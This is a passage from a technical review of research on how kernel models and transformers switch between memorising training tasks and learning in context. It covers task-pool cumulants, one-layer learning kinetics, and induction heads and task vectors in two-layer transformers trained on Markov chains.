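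With common kernels, the simplest functions have the largest eigenvalues. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, explain why, using a single input x with variance 1. A Gaussian kernel can be written as a sum of powers of x·x′, and if the kernel is wide compared with the data, each power contributes much less than the one before. The eigenfunctions are then close to 1, x, x² − 1 and polynomials of higher degree, up to scaling. With a kernel width of 3, the eigenvalue falls about ninefold with each degree. Kernel regression therefore learns a constant first, then a straight line, then curves.

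### The shape of a task pool

Turnbull and Simon describe the task pool by its cumulants, which are numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, and the second is the covariance, which gives the spread in every direction. The third measures skewness, or lopsidedness. The fourth, excess kurtosis, shows whether extreme values are more or less common than in a normal distribution with the same variance. For a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3.

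In a normal distribution, all cumulants after the second are zero. A finite pool drawn from it has nonzero higher cumulants by chance. The pool with slopes +1 and −1, for example, matches the standard normal distribution in its first three cumulants, but its fourth is 1 − 3 = −2. A learner must therefore use at least the fourth cumulant to distinguish this pool from a normal distribution.

Turnbull and Simon prove that replacing the pool in the memorising formula with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression, adjusted to that mean and covariance. The two predictors therefore differ only because of the pool's higher cumulants and chance errors in its mean and covariance.

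### Splitting the memorising predictor

All the training answers come from tasks in the pool, so with unlimited data kernel regression arrives at the memorising predictor. On the way there, it learns that predictor's polynomial terms in order of degree. The terms of even degree are zero by symmetry. The main terms of odd degree are these:

| Degree | Taken from the context | Property of the pool | Effect on the prediction |
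|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Mean | Predicts with the average training task |
| 3 | The sum of y_i x_i | Mean and covariance | Approximates ridge regression |
| 5 | Products of two such sums | Skewness | Pulls towards stored tasks |
| 7 | Products of three such sums | Excess kurtosis | Pulls towards stored tasks |

If the pool is equally spread in all directions and the noise is weak, the terms of degree one and three together give the estimate

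ŵ ≈ m + L/(L + d + 1) · (h − m)

where m is the mean of the pool's tasks and h = (d/L) · Σ y_i x_i, the summary of the context that linear attention uses. Since h is a rough estimate of the true task, the prediction moves from the average training task towards the true one, whether or not that task is in the pool. A linear attention layer stops at nearly the same formula, while kernel regression goes on to add the higher terms.

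For example, in the two-slope pool, the memorising estimate after one example with x = 1 is tanh(4y). The best straight-line approximation to that curve on data from this pool is y/1.25, which is exactly the ridge estimate. Adding a y³ term changes the best approximation to about 1.23y − 0.20y³.

| Terms in the estimate | Estimate for new slope 0.3 | Estimate for stored slope 1 | Mean squared error on the pool | Mean squared error on new slopes |
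|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| y and y³ | 0.36 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Each added term lowers the error on the pool and moves the estimate for the new slope closer to +1. The error on new slopes is highest in the middle row because y³ becomes very large for steep slopes. The y³ term corresponds to degree seven in the general theory. Its coefficient contains the pool's excess kurtosis as a factor, so the term would vanish for a symmetric pool with no excess kurtosis.

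The higher cumulants of a random pool shrink roughly as 1/√K, so they are about eight times smaller with 1,024 tasks than with 16. The pool's mean and covariance also come closer to those of the full distribution. The terms that pull towards stored tasks then have little effect, even after the kernel has learned them. However, the fraction of a term that kernel regression has learned depends on the term's eigenvalue, not on its contribution to the answer. The theory therefore explains why memorising does less harm with a larger pool, but not why a transformer starts to memorise later.

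The degree-three term is close to ridge regression only when contexts are long compared with d. It recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true task, which is 54% for d = 5 and L = 7, 64% for d = 8 and L = 16, and 96% for d = 3 and L = 96. Ridge regression also has higher-degree terms, which correct for overlaps between the inputs. The largest has degree five and would add 21 percentage points for d = 8 and L = 16. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning often learn this useful term early, which would help explain why transformers come closer to ridge regression than kernels do.

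### How much data the generalising stage needs

Roughly L²d²/2 eigenfunctions of degree two have larger eigenvalues than the useful degree-three term. None of them helps to predict the answer, but kernel regression has to use data to fit them first. It therefore needs about L²d²/2 training sequences to reach the generalising stage, whatever the number of tasks. This is about 613 sequences for d = 5 and L = 7, and 8,192 for the 8 dimensions and 16 examples of the founding experiments.

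The estimate is rough when d and L are small. With d = 5 and L = 7, z has 47 entries, which form 1,128 different products of two (counting squares), so the true requirement could be nearly twice the estimate. Memorising needs far more data, since the number of possible products grows steeply with degree.

### Three stages in models with fixed features

Turnbull and Simon tested the theory on a pool of 16 tasks with d = 5 and L = 7. They could run kernel regression on at most 50,000 sequences, and up to that point its measured errors closely followed the calculated curves, which extend to 10¹² sequences. The kernel first predicted with the average training task and then began to generalise. According to the theory, its error on new tasks would later rise to that of the memorising predictor, but only with vastly more data.

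Even this experiment needed a specially designed kernel. Turnbull and Simon used their knowledge of the solution to remove the even-degree terms and make every prediction linear in the new x, so the kernel needs less data than an ordinary one. They tested an ordinary Gaussian kernel separately, with pools of 1 to 256 tasks and up to about 25,600 sequences, and its errors also matched the theory.

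To reach the memorising stage, they switched to random-feature networks. These have two layers, but the first keeps its random starting values and only the output layer learns. They trained networks with 8,192 features on 8 tasks in 4 dimensions, with 5 examples per context. Between about 100,000 and a million sequences, the error on new tasks fell as the networks learned the degree-three term. After about 10 million, the degree-five term grew and the error rose again.

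A network can therefore lose its ability on new tasks even when it has no attention and cannot form new circuits. Transformers may still develop competing circuits, as Singh and colleagues found, but transience alone is not evidence that they do.

### Generalising from four tasks

If only the mean and covariance matter at first, a few well-placed tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon took 4 tasks in 3 dimensions and adjusted them to have zero mean and a variance of 1 in every direction, which forces them to be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They then trained a random-feature network with 65,536 features on contexts of 96 examples.

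The network started to generalise after about a million sequences, and its error on new tasks became almost as low as ridge regression's. It showed no sign of memorising by the end of the run, at about 820 million sequences, although it had only four tasks to store. Turnbull and Simon ran this experiment only once, and they expect the network to memorise eventually.

This is strong evidence that generalising does not require a large pool, at least in a model with fixed features. It is weaker evidence that a Gaussian shape matters, because a tetrahedron matches a normal distribution only in its mean and covariance. The tetrahedron is skewed, so the degree-five term is present, and the network avoids memorising only because it learns this term so slowly.

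They also repeated the original comparison of pool sizes with random-feature networks, using 1 to 1,024 tasks in 8 dimensions. With up to 4 tasks, the networks' error on new tasks was close to the memorising predictor's, and it then fell until there were about 64 tasks. However, Turnbull and Simon stopped each run early if the network came close to the best error on new tasks that the degree-three term allows. This was at least two orders of magnitude before the degree-five terms would begin to matter. Networks with small pools therefore failed mainly because a few random tasks leave some directions uncovered, not because they had started to look tasks up.

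### Transformers on reshaped pools

Transformers learn their own features, so they need not follow the order that a fixed kernel imposes, but two findings give some reason to expect a similar order. Karkada and colleagues found that multilayer perceptrons that learn features took longer to learn polynomials with smaller eigenvalues, as kernels do. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on ordinary text learn interactions among small groups of tokens before those among larger groups.

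*Position* (2026) distinguishes the order in which a network learns parts of a function from the order in which it learns statistics of its data. In Turnbull and Simon's regression setting, the two orders coincide because each further odd degree brings in the next cumulant of the pool.

Turnbull and Simon tested this connection directly by training 12-layer transformers on different pools of 256 tasks. They kept the dimension, context length and noise of the founding experiments, and gave every pool a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in all directions. They removed the skewness from two of the pools by pairing each of 128 tasks with its negative, then moved the tasks to reduce the excess kurtosis.

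| Pool of 256 tasks | Size of third cumulant | Size of fourth cumulant | Behaviour over 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalises, then starts to memorise |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.4 | Starts to memorise later |
| Symmetric, almost no kurtosis | 0 | at most 0.002 | Generalises to the end |

Every pool had the same number of tasks, and the network was the same size each time. The memorising predictors for the different pools had nearly the same error on new tasks, so a difference in the solution to be learned doesn't explain the result. This result is the best evidence that the theory also applies to networks with feature learning.

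The comparison between the two symmetric pools is the most informative, because the random pool differs from them in both skewness and kurtosis. The procedure also lowered the sixth cumulant in both symmetric pools, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to the fourth. Each run used 19.2 million sequences, about 15% as many as the base runs of Raventós and colleagues. Turnbull and Simon expect the network trained without kurtosis to memorise much later, using the remaining cumulants.

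### Does the number of tasks still matter?

Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. The transformer experiment does show that the number of tasks is not the only thing that matters. But in the usual experiments with random tasks, a larger pool of tasks is also more Gaussian, so those experiments could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

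The number of tasks also limits how Gaussian a pool can be. In 8 dimensions, a pool needs at least 45 tasks to match the normal distribution up to the fourth cumulant, 165 to match it up to the sixth, and 495 up to the eighth. With fewer tasks, some nonzero polynomial is zero on every task in the pool, so the average of its square is zero over the pool but positive over the normal distribution. Careful placement can replace many random tasks, but no arrangement of 256 tasks can match the normal distribution up to the eighth cumulant.

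Describing a larger pool of tasks as "more Gaussian" is also too narrow. As a pool grows, it becomes more like the distribution its tasks came from. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when they drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has strong excess kurtosis.

The number of tasks matters more clearly in the urn experiments of Cagnetta and Christensen. They drew the colour mixes uniformly from all possible mixes, so their tasks are not Gaussian either. Across different numbers of urns, colours and draws, the transformers' losses on training urns lay on a common curve when plotted against the number of draws per stored probability, so more urns delayed memorising. A standard method that reconstructs the urns from low-order statistics would require a number of sequences proportional to the square of the number of urns. The number the transformers required grew only in proportion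 to the number of urns, so they can't have been limited to that method.

The urns and the regression tasks both have a simple generalising predictor, based on colour counts for the urns and on h for regression. This may explain why networks that underfit the pool often match the distribution behind it. Networks learn a simple predictor first, and in these experiments a simple predictor is also close to the best one for new tasks. A network that learned only the mean and covariance would miss any important structure in the distribution's higher cumulants.

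### Where the theory stops

Turnbull and Simon treat only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs, leaving open whether their account holds for nonlinear tasks or for language. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, study tasks in which y is a fixed nonlinear function of w·x. They compare linear attention on fixed nonlinear features of each input with linear attention followed by a learned nonlinear function. The model with fixed features can reach a lower error on seen tasks when the pool is small and training data is plentiful, but the model with the learned function typically needs fewer training sequences. Both models use linear attention, so the comparison does not test whether nonlinear tasks go through the same three stages.

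The eigenvalue calculation is itself approximate. It assumes that the eigenvalues fall quickly with each degree, and Turnbull and Simon only sketch a proof. Their results agreed well with numerically computed eigenvalues for four types of kernel, using 4-dimensional tasks and contexts of 6 or 9 examples. The formulas that convert eigenvalues into test errors fail for one-dimensional tasks, most visibly when there is just enough data to fit the training answers.

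Models with fixed features also memorise too slowly to be a good guide to when a transformer will. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) trained models to distinguish two sets of d-dimensional inputs with the same mean and covariance, one of which was non-Gaussian along a single direction. Neural networks succeeded with a number of examples proportional to d², but random-feature models, whose features are fixed, did no better than guessing with that much data. Feature learning could give transformers a similar advantage in detecting the higher cumulants of a task pool.

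The theory also implies that a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data will memorise any finite pool of tasks, whereas Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that a transformer can only ever memorise a limited number. The theory's kernels have no such limit because they use an unlimited number of features.

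## One-layer transformers: which is learned first

Kernel models can store any number of tasks, but a real network has a fixed number of weights. This suggests that networks change from memorising to generalising because, once the pool holds more tasks than the network can store, only a general method can lower the loss further. According to this capacity explanation, the threshold K* is the number of tasks the network can store. Two results support it. Kirsch and colleagues found that larger multilayer perceptrons could fit proportionally more tasks, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small transformer raised its threshold.

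The speed explanation does not depend on the network running out of capacity. Storing more tasks takes longer, while learning to use the context takes about the same time for any number of tasks. With few tasks, the network stores them first, and using the context can then hardly lower the loss. With many tasks, it learns to use the context first. Larger networks may also store tasks faster, so their higher thresholds are consistent with both the speed and capacity explanations. Testing whether a network that generalises could have stored its whole pool would better distinguish the two.

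Nguyen and Reddy (*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*) studied this transition in a one-layer transformer, which is simple enough to analyse. They conclude that the number of training tasks at which the network switches from memorising to generalising depends on how quickly it learns to do each, rather than on its capacity.

### A task for a single layer

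Each of the K tasks is an item-label pair. The item is a random vector of 63 numbers, and its label, +1 or −1, stays the same throughout training. A training sequence contains L = 100 pairs drawn at random from these K, followed by one of the sequence's items again without its label. The network has to supply that label, either by recalling it or by copying it from the context.

The task resembles the earlier experiments with handwritten characters, but here the repeated item is an exact copy, and each item in the context shares a position with its label. One attention layer can therefore find the matching item and read its label, without the extra layer that an induction head needs.

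The network has one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron with 512 units in each hidden layer. Nguyen and Reddy tested copying on sequences of new pairs, and recall on known items that did not appear in the context. The network stored the labels and could not copy when there were far fewer than 10,000 pairs, but copied and could not recall when there were far more. Close to 10,000, runs with different random starting weights ended in one state or the other, as Kirsch and colleagues had seen with scrambled images.

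### Two parts that add up

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a reduced model with two separate parts. A perceptron sees only the query item and produces a score, which is positive if it favours the label +1 and negative if it favours −1. An attention head compares the query with the items in the context and produces a second score:

attention score = v · (a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + … + a_Lℓ_L), with a_j proportional to exp(β x_j·x)

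Here x is the query, ℓ_j is the label of item x_j, and the attention weights a_j add up to 1. β controls how strongly attention concentrates on matching items, and v controls how much the labels found this way affect the answer. The model adds the two scores to get z, then computes the probability that the label is +1 as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The reduced model uses β and v in place of the full transformer's three attention matrices, which have 12,675 entries in total.

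When the items have many dimensions, x_j·x is close to 1 for the query's copy and close to 0 for every other item. The copy's share of the attention is then

e^β / (e^β + L − 1)

With 100 items, this share is 1% at β = 0, about half at β = 4.6 and 99.6% at β = 10.

### How stored labels slow down copying

Both β and v start near zero. While they are small, the average loss is approximately

perceptron's own loss − (u/L) · (v·e^β − c·v²/2)

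where u is the average probability that the perceptron gives to the wrong label, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the perceptron. Gradient descent changes v and β in proportion to the slope of the loss:

dv/dt = (u/L) · (e^β − c·v)

dβ/dt = (u/L) · v·e^β

Time t is proportional to the number of training steps. At the start, v grows while attention is still spread evenly over all items, because the query repeats one of the items in the context. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the query's label has a 55% chance of being +1, so the average label is a weak clue. Once v is positive, more attention to the repeated item lowers the loss, so β grows too. The factor e^β then speeds up the growth of both, and after a long plateau the network suddenly starts to copy that item's label.

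The growth rates of v and β contain the factor u/L. The 1/L is there because evenly spread attention gives the copy only 1/L of the weight. The value of u starts at ½ and falls as the perceptron stores labels. When the perceptron gives the right label a probability of 99% on average, v and β grow about 50 times more slowly than they would with an untrained perceptron.

The perceptron can slow the attention head's learning even though they share no weights, because when the perceptron already predicts a label, the attention head has little error left to reduce. Until copying appears, the attention head hardly slows the perceptron's memorisation, because the head's effect on the loss is only of order 1/L.

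### The condition for generalising

Nguyen and Reddy solve these equations approximately for v = 0 and a small starting value β₀. Early in training, c·v is negligible, and dividing one equation by the other gives v² = 2(β − β₀). They insert this into the equation for β and integrate until β grows without limit. Copying appears at the time t when

2 × (area under the curve of u up to t) = √(2π) · L · e^(−β₀)

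If the perceptron learned nothing, u would stay at ½ and the left side would equal t. The right side is therefore the time that copying takes on its own, about 250 for L = 100 and β₀ = 0. As the perceptron learns, the left side grows more and more slowly and may never reach the right side. The final value of the left side measures how long the perceptron takes to memorise the pool, and the network learns to copy only if this is longer than copying takes on its own.

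As an illustration, suppose that u falls exponentially, as ½·e^(−t/T). The memorising time is then T, and copying appears at these times:

| Memorising time T | Time at which copying appears |
|---|---|
| 200 | Never |
| 260 | About 865 |
| 300 | About 540 |
| 1,000 | About 290 |
| Unlimited | About 250 |

Copying is delayed for a long time only when the memorising time is just above 250. In most runs, it appears fairly early or not at all, which explains the two outcomes near the threshold. The random starting weights can determine which outcome occurs because β₀ appears in an exponent.

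The capacity explanation follows from the same condition. If the perceptron can't store all the labels, u never falls to zero, so the area under its curve grows without limit and copying always appears eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. They argue that a Zipfian distribution with α of 1 or less can have the same effect, because its rare pairs keep the loss high.

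### How memorising time grows with the pool

Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that predicts the memorising time of an ordinary perceptron, so they measured it by training perceptrons without attention on pools of 500 to 50,000 pairs. The errors fell fast enough to give a finite memorising time throughout this range, and the perceptron could store up to about 10,000 pairs almost perfectly.

The transformer therefore stopped storing labels at a pool size where its perceptron could still store them, which is direct evidence against the capacity explanation for this network. The result is plausible because each pair requires storing only one of two labels, and the perceptron has hundreds of thousands of weights.

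The memorising time grew roughly as K^0.7, so doubling the pool multiplies it by about 1.6. With a fixed batch size, doubling the pool also halves how often each pair appears as the query per step, so the perceptron needs about 19% fewer appearances of each pair.

At the threshold, the memorising time equals the time that copying takes on its own. Since the first grows as K^0.7 and the second as L·e^(−β₀), the threshold is

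K* ∝ (L·e^(−β₀))^(1/0.7)

or about L^1.43 for a fixed β₀. A context twice as long requires about 2.7 times as many pairs before the network generalises. The extra items don't help with copying here, because only one item matches the query and every other item dilutes the attention it receives.

### Tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested the reduced model's predictions on the original transformer. They trained it with different context lengths and pool sizes, and located the threshold for each context length L by fitting an S-shaped curve to copying accuracy. The threshold grew as L^1.41, close to the predicted L^1.43.

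This is a demanding test because the predicted exponent came from perceptrons trained without any context. The near-perfect match is partly luck, since any exponent between 0.65 and 0.75 rounds to 0.7, and that range would give predictions from 1.33 to 1.54. Still, a fixed storage limit would not explain why the threshold depends on L at all, because a longer context does not change the number of weights that store labels.

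To measure how long copying takes to learn on its own, they drew a new pool at every training step, so the network could not memorise anything. They trained about 100 networks for each context length L and recorded when copying accuracy passed 95%. As predicted, the median time grew in proportion to L. The same was true in a two-layer transformer.

Some runs took much longer than the median. The theory predicts this long tail because the learning time depends on e^(−β₀). If β₀ varies symmetrically between runs, a value below the average adds more time than a value equally far above it saves.

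About 250 runs near the threshold showed the expected split. With 9,666 pairs, networks either learned to copy early or still had not learned when training stopped after about 450,000 steps.

A more unusual test used balanced labels, with exactly 50 of each kind in every context. The average label then gives no clue, and the loss is flat at v = β = 0. From there, training can move towards copying, where v and β are both positive, or in the opposite direction, where both are negative. In the second case, the attention head avoids the copy and uses the opposite of the other items' labels. This helps very slightly, because only 49 of those 99 labels are of the correct kind.

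Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 transformers at each pool size on such balanced sequences. The threshold was much higher than before. Even with 31,336 pairs, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to copy, and some settled on intermediate solutions. The speed at which labels are stored cannot alone explain this result, so the result also supports the model's account of how copying begins.

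### Why copying can fade

Copying does not prevent memorising, but it slows it down, just as stored labels slow down copying. Once attention finds the right item reliably, the loss is approximately

m·e^(−v)

where m measures how much the perceptron still has to learn. It is the average of e^(−s), with s the perceptron's score in favour of the right label, and it falls from 1 towards 0 as the perceptron memorises. At v = 5, the factor e^(−v) makes memorising about 150 times slower. Slow storing of this kind would also fit the continuing drift towards the memorising predictor that Wurgaft and colleagues saw in regression networks above the threshold.

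Without regularisation, v keeps growing and the reduced model continues to copy. L2 regularisation of v adds λv²/2 to the loss, which pulls v back towards zero. The two forces balance where

v·e^v = m/λ

With λ = 0.001, v is about 5.2 when m is 1, 1.7 when m is 0.01 and 0.6 when m is 0.001. As the perceptron memorises, copying reduces the loss by less and less, and the penalty for keeping v large begins to outweigh that reduction. Copying fades when m has fallen to about the size of λ.

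In the full transformer, copying faded when Nguyen and Reddy regularised the attention layer more heavily than the perceptron. Stronger regularisation of attention made it fade sooner, but too much prevented it from appearing at all. The theory also predicts how performance on new pairs relates to recall while copying is in place:

recall loss ≈ −½ · log(copying loss)

For a copying loss of 0.01, the predicted recall loss is 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. When no item matches, the attention head picks the most similar one and copies its label with high confidence, and that label is wrong half the time. After copying has faded, the same relation holds with the two losses swapped. The transformer's losses closely followed both predictions.

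This account fits the earlier finding that weight decay on the perceptrons alone, but not on attention alone, made in-context learning of handwritten characters last longer. However, it does not explain why in-context learning also faded without regularisation. Imperfect matching may explain that, since only Nguyen and Reddy's items were exact copies.

### Are the two parts independent?

Nguyen and Reddy assume, without deriving it from the transformer, that the scores of the two parts are added together. In the real network, the perceptron receives the sum of the query and the attention layer's output, so it takes part in both recall and copying. The successful predictions suggest that the assumption works well for this network, but they don't show that it holds for others.

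Singh and colleagues found an exception in their two-layer network, where in-context learning shares its second layer with a hybrid form of recall. They reassigned the labels in every sequence, so only the context could help. In the reduced model, this should make copying appear as early as possible, because u stays at ½, but in their network it led to a long plateau. Learning became fast when they supplied a second layer from a network that had learned the hybrid. Being able to use stored labels had therefore helped in-context learning develop.

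They also found evidence of a race between the hybrid and in-context learning. They first trained a network on data that only the hybrid could solve, then switched to data that either method could solve. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched after the hybrid had fully formed. Which method formed first therefore mattered in this network too, although the two methods were not independent.

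Musat and colleagues prove a similar slowing effect for two-layer transformers without perceptrons. In their data, common tokens usually have a fixed partner, which the network can memorise, while rare tokens never occur twice. Once the network has memorised the partners, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)·s

of its former size, where r is the share of rare tokens and s is how often a common token appears with a different partner. If r is 10% and s is 20%, 28% of the gradient remains. The induction head then forms later, but it can still form, because the memorised partners do not solve every sequence. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, stored labels can solve every training sequence, so the gradient can shrink almost to zero.

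Musat and colleagues also prove that, in long contexts, the gradient grows in proportion to the number of times the relevant pair occurs. This matches the factor 1/L in Nguyen and Reddy's equations, where the relevant pair normally occurs once among L items. Both papers rely on simplifying assumptions. Musat and colleagues' result for memorised partners is exact only when the vocabulary is very large, the memory is fully formed, and the network's weights already lie on the low-dimensional surface they study.

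The reduced model also treats different items as having no overlap, although at most 63 vectors can be perpendicular to one another in 63 dimensions and the context holds 100 items. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail if contexts become too long for a given dimension, but did not work out at what length. The exponent of 0.7 was measured for one type of perceptron on random labels, so another architecture or dataset could have a different exponent and threshold. Nguyen and Reddy also note that natural tasks may not allow a clear distinction between memorising and generalising.

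Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity sets the threshold in other networks. Gibson and colleagues later found evidence of two thresholds in two-layer transformers, a lower one set by speed and a higher one set by capacity.

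## Two-layer transformers: a speed threshold and a capacity threshold

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on pools of ten-state Markov chains, a task for which Park and colleagues had described two memorising and two generalising strategies. They traced the circuit behind each strategy and studied what determines which one a network uses. They conclude that there are two thresholds. Above about 94 chains, a network generalises because it learns to do so before it can memorise. Above several thousand, it lacks the capacity to memorise the chains and should keep generalising however long it trains. They tested the lower threshold by direct intervention but inferred the upper one by extrapolation.

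Their standard network has one attention head in each layer and a vector of 64 numbers at each position, which makes about 91,000 weights. It reads sequences of up to 256 states.

### Cutting one connection at a time

Each attention step and each multilayer perceptron in a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later parts take as input. Each part's input is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier parts, and the network can be drawn as a graph, here with 23 connections. Gibson and colleagues cut these connections one at a time by replacing the vector passing along each with its average over 512 sequences, which removes whatever was specific to one sequence. They measured how much each cut changed the predictions and kept the connections that mattered most. They then cut all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked.

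They found an induction head in a network trained on 1,024 chains. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) with discovering this type of circuit. In this network, the first attention layer attaches to each position the state that came just before it. If the current state is 3, the second attention layer picks out the positions with a 3 attached and averages the states there. The average shows how often each state has followed state 3 so far. This computation doesn't depend on which chains were in the training pool.

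In a network trained on 32 chains, they found a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head. Its first attention layer also looks at the previous state, but its second spreads its attention over the whole sequence. The first perceptron turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence so far

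The second perceptron combines φ with the current state and returns the probabilities of the next state. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector, because it tells the second perceptron which stored chain to use. (It is part of the network's internal computation, unlike the vector w that defines a regression task.)

The circuit needs the first perceptron because attention alone can only add a vector for each state to a vector for the state before it. For example, one chain might alternate between two states while another stays in each state for a long time before switching. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so the average of these sums is the same for both. The perceptron can give each pair of consecutive states its own vector, and the averages then differ.

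Both circuits use two layers, which explains why a one-layer transformer in the same experiments never learned to use pairs of states. The tracing was less successful for memorising networks trained on 64 and 128 chains. The connections found with 32 chains were not enough to reproduce these networks' performance, and adding a few more helped only slightly.

### Swapping the task vector

If φ encodes which chain generated the sequence, replacing φ should change the network's predictions to match a different chain. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on sequences from chain A and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran the network on sequences from chain B, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. The network now predicted with A's transition probabilities, starting from B's current state. If the B sequence had just reached state 4, for example, the network gave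 chain A's probabilities for transitions out of state 4. This also worked with 64 and 128 chains, so the task vector still determined which chain's probabilities the network used, even in networks whose full circuit was harder to trace.

The vector φ could identify the chain, or it could list the transition frequencies in the context, from which the second perceptron would identify the chain. The swap is consistent with both. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from φ. For small enough pools, the decoders could read the chain's identity better from φ than from vectors optimised to hold transition frequencies. They could never read the frequencies better from φ than from vectors optimised to identify the chain. The task vector in a memorising network therefore seems to represent how likely each stored chain is.

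In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained a six-layer transformer on three Markov chains and found one direction in its internal vectors for each chain. In the middle layers, the network's state was close to a weighted average of the three directions, and the weights followed the true probability of each chain given the context. When the researchers set these weights themselves, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of chains.

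They also showed that one network can both memorise and generalise when some chains are much more common in training than others. In these experiments, three chains supplied 90% of the training sequences and a large number of others shared the remaining 10%. Removing the directions for the three common chains eliminated the network's gain from context on those chains, but reduced its gain on new chains by only 13%. Removing a separate, nearly perpendicular set of directions eliminated the gain on new chains and reduced the gain on the common ones by about 2%.

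### How the induction head gets started

The network first predicts each state by how often it has occurred, and only later uses pairs. To study this change, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to an attention-only model, trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Two numbers governed the change: δ, the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of the second layer's matching. Both must be large for an induction head to work.

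A rough calculation suggests that neither number helps unless the other is already above zero, so the network might stay where it is or drift in the wrong direction. A more careful one finds two weak effects that push both numbers up from the start:

dβ/dt ≈ I · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/L) / 3L

dδ/dt ≈ F / 3L

I and F are positive constants that depend on how the chains are drawn, and F is about 0.08 here. F is positive because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so the previous state weakly predicts the next one. The finished induction head does not use this correlation, but it starts the first layer attending to the right position. As the theory predicts, when Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, δ grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it.

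The theory also predicts that the induction head appears after a time proportional to L/log L, so doubling the context from 256 to 512 states should multiply that time by about 1.8. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a time proportional to L² for a different task and a modified transformer, so the same doubling would quadruple the time. Neither formula is a general law. Gibson and colleagues confirmed theirs in a fuller network trained by plain gradient descent, but it failed when they used the position encoding of their standard transformer.

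This time does not depend on K, which matters for the thresholds. In the standard transformer too, the induction head appeared after about the same number of steps for every pool above the lower threshold.

### The speed threshold

Memorising takes longer with more chains, so the two circuits are in a race much like the one in one-layer transformers. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a mixture:

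prediction = θ · (prediction of circuit A) + (1 − θ) · (prediction of circuit B)

Training increases the share θ when circuit A gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit B does. Each circuit learns at a rate proportional to its share. A circuit with a small early lead therefore gains a larger share and learns faster, while the other slows down, even if it would have been better in the end.

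To find the threshold, the researchers measured how much of the second layer's attention went to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. They counted an induction head as formed once this share passed 45%, which put the threshold K₁* at about 94 chains. They then trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

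This split is typical of a race, but the network might instead switch to generalising because that gives a lower loss, regardless of how fast it learns each strategy. When an induction head fails to form, the network first memorises by using single-state frequencies. This strategy gets worse as the pool grows because more chains have similar frequencies. Beyond some pool size, even a perfect version of it has a higher loss than generalising from pairs.

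Gibson and colleagues tested the race with two interventions. In one, they reduced the gradient for the first layer's attention to the previous state tenfold, and trained for longer to compensate. This slowed the learning of the induction head but not the single-state memorising, which doesn't use the previous state. The threshold roughly doubled. The intervention doesn't change the size of the network or the lowest loss either strategy can reach, so only the difference in speed can explain the shift.

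In the other, they identified the chain behind each sequence by adding a learned vector for that chain to the second perceptron's input. Memorising became faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret, because the rise probably reflects more than speed. Identifying the chain can also make memorisation more accurate, and the added vectors give the network 64 extra adjustable numbers per chain.

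Limited capacity cannot explain the threshold of 94. Networks trained on somewhat larger pools generalise first but later memorise their chains, so they have the capacity to store more than 94.

### The capacity threshold

For pools above K₁*, Gibson and colleagues measured how long a network keeps generalising. They started the clock when the induction head formed and stopped it when the training loss fell below that of the generalising predictor, which is impossible without some memorising. The time grew with K approximately as

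1 / (K₂* − K)²

This expression becomes infinite at K₂*, which is about 7,000 chains in the best fit. They hypothesise that the network never memorises when there are more chains than this.

A second estimate comes from counting the individual chains that networks memorised. A chain counted as memorised if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than the generalising predictor's, since networks trained on unlimited chains showed chance differences of about that size. With more than about 256 chains, networks memorised only part of the pool, and that part shrank as the pool grew. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

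Both estimates are extrapolations. The one based on individual chains extrapolates twice, because Gibson and colleagues first estimated what share of the chains the network would eventually memorise by fitting a curve to each training run. The straight line is also a strong assumption. If a network could always store 500 chains, it would memorise half of a pool of 1,000 and a twentieth of a pool of 10,000, and the share would never reach zero. For K₂* to exist as described, an overfull pool must stop the network from storing any chains, not just the surplus.

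A limit somewhere in this range is plausible. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so the total rises from 8,460 for 94 chains, less than a tenth of the number of weights, to 630,000 for 7,000 chains, about seven times the number of weights.

### What limits the lookup

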